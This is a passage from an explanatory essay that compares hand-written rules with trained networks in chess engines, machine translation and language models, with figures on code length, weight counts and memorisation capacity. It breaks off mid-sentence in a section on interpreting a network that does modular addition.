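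Deep Blue's 3½ to 2½ win over six games is weak evidence that it was the stronger player, but later programs left little doubt that hand-written rules could outplay the best humans. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, another program with a hand-written evaluation, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires while running on a mobile phone. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed, so better instructions had made up for much slower hardware. In at least one demanding domain, an untrained program can play better than any human.

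### Search and evaluation in one position

A chess program of this kind has two main parts. The search tries moves and replies, and the evaluation scores the positions the search reaches.

Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on d1 and pawns on a2, b2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on d8 and pawns on d5, e6, f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and the evaluation counts a queen as nine points and a pawn as one. White can take the pawn on d5 with the queen and go one point ahead. But the search also covers Black's replies, and the pawn on e6 can then take the queen, which leaves White eight points behind. If White plays h3 instead, Black can't capture anything and the score stays level, so the program ranks h3 higher.

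If the program has already examined h3, McCarthy's 1956 shortcut lets it drop the queen move as soon as it finds that one reply. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, leads to about 3 × 10^15 positions. Deep Blue would have needed five months to examine them all, but only about half a second with the shortcut and good guesses about which moves to try first.

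The search has to stop somewhere, and counting pieces is too crude a way to judge the positions it reaches. In the example, both sides have the same pieces, but White's a- and b-pawns and Black's d-pawn are "passed", meaning that no enemy pawn can block or capture them on their way to promotion. Black's has advanced further, but White has two. Someone has to decide how many hundredths of a point each is worth, and how that changes if the queens come off the board. Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 such patterns. Hsu's team had at first emphasised speed, but for these chips they made it secondary and tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus others to address the known weaknesses of computers.

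### Stockfish replaces its written evaluation

Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have developed since 2008, took written evaluation further than Deep Blue. Experts chose the chess concepts, and the volunteers tested each change by playing the new version against the old one in thousands of games on donated computers. They also used such games to tune the numbers in the evaluation, which was already a little like training, except that people had decided what each number meant.

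In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that could do the same job. They called it NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", and borrowed the design from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Each of its inputs represents a fact such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy queen on d8". With 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece and 64 squares for that piece, there are 40,960 possible facts. Each has 256 weights:

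64 × 10 × 64 × 256 = 10.5 million weights

At most 30 of the facts are true at once, because a full board has 30 pieces besides the kings. The program adds up their weights, and a few much smaller layers turn the sums into a score. When a knight moves to an empty square, one fact stops being true and another becomes true, so the program subtracts one set of 256 weights and adds another instead of adding them all up again. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

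Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), with a draw counting as half. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the network played 92.8 points stronger than the written evaluation in 60,000 games on one processor thread, and 89.5 points stronger in 40,000 longer games on eight threads. The network scored 63 per cent in the first test. The new version was stronger even though it examined only half as many positions a second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

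The developers trained the network to predict the scores that a moderately deep search had given millions of positions. At first those scores came from programs with hand-written evaluations, so the hand-written rules helped train the network that replaced them. Later networks learned mostly from the games of Leela Chess Zero, a program that had learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself.

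Stockfish kept both evaluations for three years. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a patch in the same month gained about 20 more Elo points by using the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material, and the faster written rules otherwise. In July 2023 the developers deleted the written rules, which Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* puts at roughly 25 per cent of the program's code. Stockfish had over 10,000 lines, so they removed about 3,000. The deletion lowered Stockfish's rating by about two points, a loss so small that the developers ran three tests of 100,000 games each to measure it. By then the written evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a gap at which the weaker player scores 19 per cent of the available points.

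At 320 bits a line, 3,000 lines take up about a million bits. The first network's weights, at 16 bits each, take up 168 million bits. Training therefore shortened the hand-written part of Stockfish but made its complete description much longer.

People still write the code that applies the rules of chess, searches for moves, controls thinking time and runs the network. The search includes many rules about which moves to try first and which to skip, and these have kept improving. In one user's test, reported in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, Stockfish 16 without its network was 30 to 40 rating points stronger at fast games than the last version before NNUE, and it still ranked among the top 15 or so engines.

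Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first official version without the hand-written evaluation, and it added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. Stockfish 18, released in early 2026, gives its main network extra inputs showing which pieces threaten which. A large enough network could presumably have learned to work out these threats from the positions of the pieces, but the developers found it worthwhile to supply them directly.

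### AlphaZero and a network that does not search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned its evaluation with no human chess knowledge beyond the rules. It began with random weights and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of Google's specialised processors. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, which still used a hand-written evaluation, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million because its network was slower to run, but the network was much better at choosing which moves to examine. DeepMind's programmers still wrote the search procedure by hand.

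In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tried to do without search as well. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models. The training data came from 10 million human games, and Stockfish 16 supplied about 15 billion scores for individual moves. A short program lists the legal moves, the network scores each one, and the program plays the one with the highest score. The network reached a fast-chess rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

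| System | Search | Evaluation | Weights | Positions a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Written | Written, about 8,000 patterns | No network | 200 million |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Written | Trained | Over 20 million | 60,000 |
| Stockfish with NNUE, 2020 | Written | Trained, with written rules for lopsided positions | 10.5 million | 50 million |
| DeepMind's transformer, 2024 | Only a list of legal moves | Trained | 270 million | One evaluation for each legal move |

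The transformer did not search while it played, but it was trained on the results of search. Stockfish had searched to produce each of the 15 billion scores, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The network is in part a compressed record of that work, rather like the table McDermott imagined someone filling in by running a program in advance. It also tended to dither in won positions, because several moves looked certain to win and it had no memory of its plan. In some of those cases, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves.

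Training can take over much of what search does, but it takes a lot of resources to replace a short procedure this way. Since 2020, Stockfish has won nearly all the finals of the main computer chess championship, mostly against Leela, and both programs combine a hand-written search with a trained evaluation. Matovic (2024), in *In what file I can find stockfish's evaluation?*, believed that Xiphos was the last engine with a hand-written evaluation in the top ten of a leading rating list.

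### From phrases to one network

In translation, the older system was statistical and had already learned much of its content from data. Before that, Google used Systran for many languages, and Systran's linguists wrote its dictionaries and grammar rules. Google began replacing Systran with the statistical system in 2006 and finished the following year.

The statistical system was "phrase-based". Software compared millions of sentences with their existing translations to build a table of short phrases and the probability of each possible translation. To translate "la maison bleue", the system looked up its parts, tried them in various orders and scored the results with a language model, which was a table of how often short sequences of words occur in English. "The blue house" is far more common than "the house blue", so the system chose it. Dean (2026) recalls in *Google Translate is turning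 20!* that the first version used the largest model of five-word sequences at the time. People wrote the programs that aligned the sentences, extracted the phrases, reordered them and combined the scores, and they optimised these pieces more or less separately.

In 2016 Google replaced the separate parts of its translation system with one neural network. The network converts the whole sentence into lists of numbers, then produces the translation a fragment at a time, giving the most weight to the most relevant parts of the original. Its developers expected to need three years, but launched the first language pair, Chinese to English, after about one. Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* reported about 18 million translations a day for that pair.

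Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google’s Neural Machine Translation System*, asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 to 6, using 500 sentences for each pair:

| Languages | Phrase-based | Neural | Human translator | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
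| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Scientific American reported that the new system made about 60 per cent fewer errors. That figure appears to come from the last column, which measures how far the ratings rose towards those of human translators, not from a count of mistakes. The sentences were also fairly simple and raters saw each one on its own, so the test couldn't detect a pronoun that no longer matched a name two sentences earlier. The improvement was still large for one change to a system that engineers had been refining for ten years.

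### Half a million lines, or five hundred

People often illustrate this change with the claim that Google's translation code shrank from 500,000 lines to 500. The claim seems to have first appeared in print as a headline in the newsletter Import AI, *Google shrinks language translation code from 500,000 to 500 lines with AI* (Clark, 2017). Researchers at Stanford soon repeated it in talks. Ré cites Clark in *Theory & Systems for Weak Supervision* and presents the reduction as "1000x Productivity". Ratner (2018) uses the same numbers as evidence of faster development.

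Ré's slide has "500 lines of dataflow", while Ratner's has "lines of code". Dataflow code defines a network's layers and how numbers pass between them, and a framework such as Google's TensorFlow carries out the calculations. On that reading, the 500 lines describe only the network. They would leave out TensorFlow, which has grown to more than a million lines, and the programs that collect and clean the training text and deliver translations to users. A teaching version of a similar translator that Google published in 2017 takes a few thousand lines, even with TensorFlow doing the arithmetic. A thousandfold reduction is therefore plausible for the core of the translator, but probably too high for everything people had to write and maintain.

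The 500 lines don't include the weights either. According to a later Google paper, the network has 278 million parameters, which take up about 9 billion bits, or about one gigabyte, at 32 bits each. But the older system also had enormous tables. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google described language models with up to 300 billion word sequences, which would fill 300 gigabytes even at one byte each. If the tables in use were anything like that large, the translation system's complete description shrank along with its code, the opposite of what happened with Stockfish.

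Google's system for extracting order numbers and travel dates from emails, which had used hand-written rules since 2013, provides a better documented count. *Migrating a privacy-safe information extraction system to a Software 2.0 design* (2020) reports that the developers had not improved coverage for several months because new rules kept introducing errors. A trained system soon surpassed the rules in both precision and coverage, and let the developers delete about 45,000 lines of code.

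The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this way of building programs "Software 2.0". Warden (2017), in *Deep Learning is Eating Software*, reported seeing it every day at Google and predicted that within ten years most software jobs wouldn't involve programming. With a year left, trained models write a great deal of code, but people still have to check it.

### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward, drew a general conclusion from cases like these in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually stalls, and general methods that use more computing power overtake these programs. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. He thought the contents of minds were "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that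 people should write only the methods that can find and capture that complexity.

Deep Blue is one of Sutton's examples even though it did no learning, because he credits its victory to massive search. But its builders also put in thousands of patterns from chess books. Written knowledge remained part of the strongest chess programs for most of the next two decades, so a researcher who followed Sutton's lesson in 1997 would have waited a long time to see it succeed in chess. Sutton gives no time limit for "the long run", which makes his claim hard to refute. Still, Stockfish's developers eventually deleted its written chess knowledge, as he would have expected, and the same thing happened at Google with translation and email.

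The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Networks that recognise images, for example, work well partly because people designed them to treat a cat the same way wherever it appears in the picture. The chess and translation programs partly support Brooks's view. People chose the inputs to Stockfish's network and wrote the search around it. Google's engineers decided how many layers the translator should have, how to split words into fragments and what the training should reward. They also had to supply the examples. In *The Role of Massively Multi-Task and Weak Supervision in Software 2.0*, Ratner, Hancock and Ré call labelled training data a critical ingredient that is often prohibitively expensive.

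Brooks is right that people still do this work, but little of it involves writing long programs. All the code left in Stockfish is short enough for a few people to write in a year or two, at 10,000 lines each. Sutton's claim concerns the content, such as the value of a passed pawn or the best translation of a phrase, rather than who writes the search and learning code. On content, the evidence mostly supports him.

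The parts still written by hand were mainly those people could state briefly and exactly. A few lines of code get a knight's moves right every time, so there was no need to train a network to learn them. But nobody could say precisely how much a passed pawn is worth in every position, and handwritten estimates kept needing exceptions. Dean (2022) makes a similar point in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, where he says that programming a robot by hand would require anticipating every situation in a kitchen or an office.

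A program can also combine trained and handwritten parts. *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018* (Hart, 2018) describes a trained replacement for a database index, the structure that finds where a record is stored. A network predicts the record's approximate position. Because the developers know all the records in advance, they can calculate the network's largest possible error, and handwritten code then searches within that distance of the prediction to find the exact record. One version was 60 per cent faster than the usual index and a twentieth of the size.

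### Why a closed game may be a poor guide

Either method could look better in chess than it would be at other tasks. Written programs did well because the rules of chess fit on a page and both players see the whole board. A search can therefore predict exactly what each move does, but it can't do this for a remark in a conversation. So Deep Blue's victory is weak evidence that people could write a program for open-ended behaviour.

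Training also has advantages in chess. The rules decide who won, so AlphaZero could produce as many marked examples as it needed without a teacher. Stockfish's developers can detect a change of two Elo points by playing 100,000 games. Dean told the same audience in 2018 that this kind of automatic search needs a good measure of what one really cares about. Translation has no such measure, so Google had to pay people to rate a few thousand sentences. For running a company or advising a friend, even the raters might disagree, and the results might take years to appear.

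A program trained with a good measure of success can still have weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, largely by letting KataGo surround one of its own groups of stones and then capturing the surrounding stones. The method doesn't work on human players of even modest skill, but an amateur who learned it beat KataGo without a computer's help. Millions of games of self-play had not exposed the fault, because no opponent in those games had played that way.

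## Language models, where the code is short and the parameters are many

The code of a language model contains almost nothing about any subject, whereas Stockfish's developers still write code that is only useful for chess. The same program will learn English, Icelandic or Python depending on its training text. Andrej Karpathy, who coined the term Software 2.0, has published several small programs that show how little code people need to write. The shortest, *microgpt*, appeared in February 2026. Its 200 lines of Python train a network on a list of 32,033 names and then generate new ones, such as "karia" and "vialan". Karpathy calls whatever a larger system adds "just efficiency".

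### What people have to write

The program first converts text into tokens. Microgpt has 27 different tokens, one for each letter from a to z and one that marks the beginning or end of a name. Large models have about 100,000, so a common word such as "the" is a single token.

The network predicts the next token. For the name "emma" it makes five predictions, one for each letter and one for the marker that ends the name. Each time, it gives each of the 27 tokens a probability, and the program computes the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct token. A network that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3, and one that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. After microgpt has trained on 1,000 names, its loss is about 2.37, roughly what it would be if the network were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

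Inside the network, each token starts as a list of 16 numbers that depends on the token and its position. A layer then changes this list in two steps. In the first, called attention, the token collects information from earlier ones. The program multiplies its list by three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and mixes their values in proportion to how well they match. At the second "m" of "emma", for example, a trained network might look for a recent vowel. If "e" scores 2 and the other three tokens (the marker and both "m"s) score 0, then "e" gets this share of the mixture:

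2.718² / (2.718² + 3) = 7.39 / 10.39 = 71 per cent

In the second step, the layer processes each token separately. It expands the 16 numbers to 64, replaces the negative ones with zero, and reduces the result back to 16. The program adds the output of each step to the list that step started with. microgpt has one layer, but a large model repeats the same code for a hundred or more layers, each with its own weights. Finally, another table turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

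Training needs a rule for changing the weights. Starting from the loss, the program works backwards through every addition and multiplication to find each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The simplest rule is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, the gradient is 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.48. Karpathy uses a refinement called Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients by their typical size, so that weights with small gradients don't change too slowly. Nobody writes a definition of a vowel into the code, or a rule that "q" usually comes before "u".

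The number of weights follows from a few settings. A layer that works on lists of *n* numbers has 4*n*² weights for attention and 8*n*² for the second step. For microgpt, *n* is 16, and the tables for reading tokens, positions and outputs add the rest:

12 × 16² + 27 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 27 × 16 = 4,192 weights

With 100 layers and lists of 10,000 numbers, the layers alone would have 120 billion weights.

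### Counting the lines

nanoGPT, which Karpathy (2022) published, has a training loop of about 300 lines and a network definition of about 300 more. In four days on eight graphics processors, it reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The same code also runs OpenAI's own weights for all four sizes of GPT-2. On a collection of web text, the loss falls from 3.12 for the version with 124 million weights to 2.54 for the one with 1.56 billion. That is like going from 23 equally likely tokens to 13, without any new lines.

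A program that only runs a finished model can be shorter still. Nicholas Carlini wrote one for GPT-2 in about 3,000 bytes of C, including the matrix arithmetic, the layers and the conversion of text to tokens. That is equivalent to 75 ordinary lines, though he deliberately condensed the code and it is hard to read. Karpathy's llama2.c runs models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. Its description still lists about 700 lines, but a later count of the main file, on a catalogue page titled *llama2.c*, is about 973.

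The most complete of these programs is nanochat. Its roughly 8,000 lines cover everything from training the tokenizer to a web page where people can chat with the model (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*). One setting determines the model's size. Karpathy says in *nanochat* that training a model as capable as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and now costs $72.

| Program | Lines | Bits of code, at 320 a line | Parameters | Bits of weights |
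| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| microgpt | 200 | 64,000 | 4,192 | 268,000 |
| nanoGPT, smallest GPT-2 | 600 | 192,000 | 124 million | 2 × 10^9 |
| llama2.c, with Llama 2 7B | 973 | 311,000 | 7 billion | 1.1 × 10^11 |
| nanochat, the $100 model of 2025 | 8,000 | 2.6 million | 560 million | 9 × 10^9 |

The last column allows 16 bits for each weight, except in microgpt, where Python uses 64.

### What the short programs leave out

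nanoGPT relies on seven libraries. The largest, PyTorch, calculates the gradients and runs the arithmetic on graphics processors, and has well over a million lines. Even microgpt needs a Python interpreter, and the Linux kernel beneath many of these systems has about 40 million lines. But very little of this is specific to language models, and microgpt shows how much of PyTorch the method strictly requires. Its own code for calculating gradients takes about forty lines. Most of the rest of PyTorch makes the work faster or more convenient, or supports other kinds of network.

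Large models need further code because they don't fit on one processor. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to hold the weight, its gradient and Adam's running averages. A trillion weights therefore need 16 terabytes, or 200 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, not counting memory for intermediate results. Programmers have to divide the work among the processors, synchronize them and recover when one fails. Others write software that removes duplicates and poor text from the training data and decides how much to take from each source. Karpathy warns that a wrong setting at this scale can waste millions of dollars of computing, so teams run many smaller experiments first. The settings they choose might fit on a page, so the length of the code doesn't reflect the work it took to find them.

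Another large addition is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the results. Each task needs an environment, such as a copy of faulty software with tests that check whether a repair works. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes an automated process that generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. People still had to decide what would count as success, and they put knowledge into the system through the tests they design, even when they write none into the network.

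The software that lets a model act can be larger than the code that trains it. A coding agent sends the model a request, runs the command the model returns, adds the result to the conversation and repeats. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code. Nolan (2026) reported that it had about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, which is more than sixty times the length of nanochat. AI models may well have written much of that code.

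An agent doesn't have to be that long. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents, which vary in size by a factor of about a thousand. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, OpenHands scored 77.6 per cent and Mini-SWE-Agent, which uses a minimal loop, scored just over 74 per cent, according to their developers. Claude Code scored 72.7 per cent. The agents didn't all use the same model, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the code. Many of the extra lines probably serve other purposes, such as asking the user's permission before deleting a file. Still, a very short agent evidently gets most of its ability from the model.

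### How much the parameters hold

Leading companies don't publish the size of their best models, but others do. Mistral Large 4, whose weights anyone can download, has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Mistral (2026). At two bytes each, they take up 2.1 terabytes, or 1.7 × 10^13 bits, nearly 3,000 times as many as in the human genome.

Most of those bits don't store a separate piece of knowledge. In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much a network can store. They invented large numbers of people and chose each one's birth date, home town, university, subject and employer at random. Because they knew how many choices there were, they could calculate exactly how much information this involved, which was about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. They then trained networks of various sizes on biographies of these people and tested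 how many facts each network could recall. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared a thousand times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared a hundred times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not change these amounts.

John Morris and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), trained networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the networks could memorize at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8. Training needs fine precision because it changes weights by tiny amounts, but the finished network makes little use of it.

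If these rates hold for much larger models, Mistral Large 4 can store 2 to 4 trillion bits, an eighth to a quarter of the bits in its file. A training text of 100 trillion tokens, at four characters a token and one bit a character, carries 400 trillion bits. The model could memorise at most about a hundredth of that, so unlike Block's lookup table, it has to rely mostly on patterns that apply to many sentences.

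Even the smaller total is probably more than intelligence requires, because a model may also store football results and the plots of forgotten novels, much as Cherniak's count of the mind included seventy years of personal memories. Nobody has measured how many of the bits a model needs for reasoning or conversation. The capacity experiments don't show this, because they deliberately used unrelated facts.

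### Weights from code, data and a seed

A trained model can be described completely without listing its weights. microgpt begins by setting the seed of Python's random-number generator to 42. As *How a GPT Works Line by Line* explains, it therefore makes the same "random" choices every time, including the initial weights and the order of the names. Anyone with the script and the list of names can reproduce its 4,192 trained weights.

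In this case the script and the data it uses take up fewer bits than the weights they produce. The script trains on one name per step for 1,000 steps, so it uses only about 3 per cent of the list. At seven characters each, those names take up 56,000 bits. The script adds 64,000, for a total of 120,000 bits, less than half the 268,000 bits of the weights.

For a large model, by contrast, the weights are a shorter description than the training text, unless the text compresses far better than anyone has managed. A training text of 100 trillion tokens fills about 400 terabytes, nearly 200 times as much as Mistral Large 4's weights. Either way, the code alone does not completely describe the model, just as ten lines did not completely describe Block's machine.

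Repeating a large training run exactly would also be difficult. When thousands of processors add numbers in a slightly different order, the rounding errors differ, and the weights of the two runs gradually diverge. In reinforcement learning, the result also depends on every response from the environments. But a second run with the same code and data would normally produce an equally capable model, so there is no need to reproduce the exact weights.

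### One operation at a time

A computer that does one thing at a time can run the same model. Mistral Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", which means that each layer has many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few of them for any token. As a result, only 52 billion of its parameters are active at once. Each active weight needs one multiplication and one addition:

52 billion × 2 = 1.04 × 10^11 operations per token

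A single processor core that does 10^10 operations a second takes about ten seconds to produce one token. A reply of 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words, takes almost an hour and a half, and somewhat longer if the network attends to a long conversation.

This assumes that the weights reach the core in time. The active ones occupy 104 gigabytes, so reading them at 10 gigabytes a second adds another ten seconds per token. The computer would also need 2.1 terabytes of memory to avoid fetching weights from a much slower disk. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a network with 10^18 parameters, a million times as many as the largest today. Reading it through once at a terabit a second would take about 90 days. To avoid fetching the weights, they propose building them into the physical structure of a device, such as a block of glass. They describe a partial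 version of this, a chip from the company Taalas with the 8 billion weights of a Llama model fixed in its circuits. It produces about 10,000 tokens a second for one user, whereas a single core doing 10^10 operations a second would need 1.6 seconds per token.

The slow computer's program could be shorter than the usual one, since it needs no code for dividing work among processors. microgpt has no such code and processes one number at a time, and Karpathy points out that its mathematics is identical to that of a large system. It trains in about a minute on his laptop, at around 3 million useful operations a second. At that speed, Mistral Large 4 would need nearly ten hours for each token.

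A single core is far too slow to train a large model. Training takes three times as many operations per token as running the model, so 100 trillion tokens would require 3 × 10^25 operations. A core doing 10^10 operations a second would need about 100 million years. Someone in 1990 could have typed in microgpt in an afternoon, if they had known what to type, but no computer then could have trained a large model with it.

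### Abilities that appear suddenly

The loss falls fairly smoothly as models grow, but some abilities seem to appear all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks, such as three-digit addition, on which small models scored almost nothing and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models.

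Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often creates the apparent jump in ability. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns credit only if all of them are right. A model that gets each token right 50 per cent of the time scores 3 per cent. At 80 per cent it scores 33, and at 95 per cent it scores 77. Steady improvement on single tokens therefore looks abrupt in the final score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared.

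Scoring doesn't seem to explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's loss falls below a certain value, even with smoother measures. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that briefly training smaller models on a task can help predict when larger ones will become able to do it without that training. The dispute is about forecasting these abilities, which nobody wrote into the code.

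### How near to human level

As of late 2026, the best models outperform most people on many tasks whose answers can be checked. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on software tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. METR considers its tests unreliable beyond that length. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

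ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what people do in an unfamiliar situation. It consists of interactive puzzles without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing a long history of moves. The code around a model can therefore matter a lot, even though the agents in *Harness Engineering* gained little from their extra code. The foundation did not claim that the result amounted to general intelligence.

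The models do worse when success is hard to define. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, and the models have improved since.

Several researchers think language models lack something fundamental. Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached general intelligence, and Yann LeCun still says that language models are not a viable path to it. In the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy gave the estimate in the title and argued that language models couldn't yet learn the way people do. The interview predates the results above, but none of those tests measures whether a system keeps learning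 for years, as an employee does. The evidence supports calling these systems human-level at a large and growing number of tasks, but not yet across the whole range of tasks people can do.

### Carmack's tens of thousands of lines

If language models are missing something, it may not take many lines of code to add. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, John Carmack, the programmer of the games Doom and Quake, said artificial general intelligence would probably take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions", so one person could conceivably write it, unlike a new web browser or operating system. He guessed that fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope, and that clear forerunners of them probably already existed in the research literature. He gave a 55 to 60 per cent chance of "signs of life" by 2030, meaning a system that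 learns much as a toddler with a learning disability does, which engineers could then improve and educate.

At 10,000 lines a year, one programmer would need five years to write 50,000 lines. Carmack's forecast is for the length of a program that learns, like Turing's child program, and doesn't include everything an intelligent system knows. He expected the program to run on many graphics processors, use data that everyone can already obtain, and then need an education.

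In the email discussion *The code for AGI will be simple* (Clark, 2022), John Clark welcomed the prediction. Telmo Menezes replied that a few lines of modern Python depend on decades of other programmers' work, and asked how many lines there were in the Linux kernel. This is a fair objection if the question is how much code the machine uses. It is a weaker reason to expect delay, because the kernel and the libraries have already been written. Clark drew the same conclusion, and said that better tools make software improve too, not just hardware.

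A more serious difficulty is that even an idea that needs only a few lines of code can take a long time to find. The rule for updating weights fits on one line, but researchers spent decades discovering which networks to use it on. No one can check Carmack's number until a general intelligence exists. nanochat shows that 8,000 lines are enough for a complete chatbot, though only a weak one. The code behind the leading models isn't public, and it may run to millions of lines if data preparation, environments and agents are included. Carmack could still be right about the core. He also thought the systems of 2022 were not close to what he had in mind, because they turned an input into an output and did not keep learning.

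### Rice's question

In 2020 Issa Rice asked online how many bits a system's source code contains compared with what the system learns, for both machine learning and people. Rice hoped the answer would help settle whether progress comes mostly from accumulated content, as Hanson thought, or from a few insights about design, as Yudkowsky thought. A program able to start learning everything else would favour Hanson's view if it took up gigabytes of source code, and Yudkowsky's if it fitted in 500 lines of Python. Rice spent half an hour looking for the figures in a paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and couldn't find them.

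In Karpathy's language model programs, the weights take up more bits than the code. The ratio is about 4 to 1 for microgpt, 3,500 to 1 for the $100 nanochat model, 10,000 to 1 for nanoGPT and 350,000 to 1 for llama2.c with Llama 2. It can be almost anything, since a programmer can enlarge the network by changing a setting.

Steven Byrnes thought the size of the weights was the wrong thing to measure, because programmers don't have to type them in. He suggested measuring how many hours programmers spend on material specific to one field, such as vision or translation. A large number would support Hanson. On this measure language models support Yudkowsky, because the same 200 lines of code can learn names, cities or poems. The environments for reinforcement learning somewhat support Hanson, since somebody has to design suitable tests for law or medicine.

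Another objection to Rice's question was that neither number determines how fast AI will arrive. A system that learns nearly everything might read millions of books in a day, or it might take years to learn because it runs so slowly, even on the largest computers. Rice was also unsure whether to count libraries, and one reply pointed out that they often carry out much of what a program does. A comparison with people would also have to include culture.

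The number of learned bits is also uncertain. One reply noted that researchers can often shrink a trained network tenfold with little loss, and sometimes a hundredfold if they accept worse results. The size of the smaller network might therefore be the true size of what the system learned. The larger network might still be necessary for finding the smaller one, because researchers usually train a large network and then compress it, and as far as anyone knew, they could not have found the small one directly.

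## Turning trained networks back into readable programs

A compressed network is still a collection of numbers set by training. A stricter test is whether people can write out what training found as an ordinary program. If they can, anyone who had thought of that program first could have written it by hand. If they can't, there may be no short program to find, or researchers may not yet know how to read the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to read trained networks.

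### A network that adds by turning a dial

The best-understood case is a small network that does clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7.

The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. It soon memorised those answers but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the unseen questions right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

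The sizes given in the paper imply that the network has about 227,000 weights, or 7 million bits at 32 bits per weight. A table of all 12,769 answers would take only 89,000 bits, at seven bits per answer. The network had room to store that table eighty times, so its size is no evidence that it contains a short method.

The method treats each number as an angle. On a dial with 113 marks, the marks are about 3.19 degrees apart, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7. These add up to 382.3 degrees, which is one full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the position of mark 7. Adding angles removes any multiple of 113 automatically because a full turn ends at the mark where it started.

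The network can't add angles directly, so it works with their sines and cosines. For a dial that turns *k* times as fast, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network then does the following:

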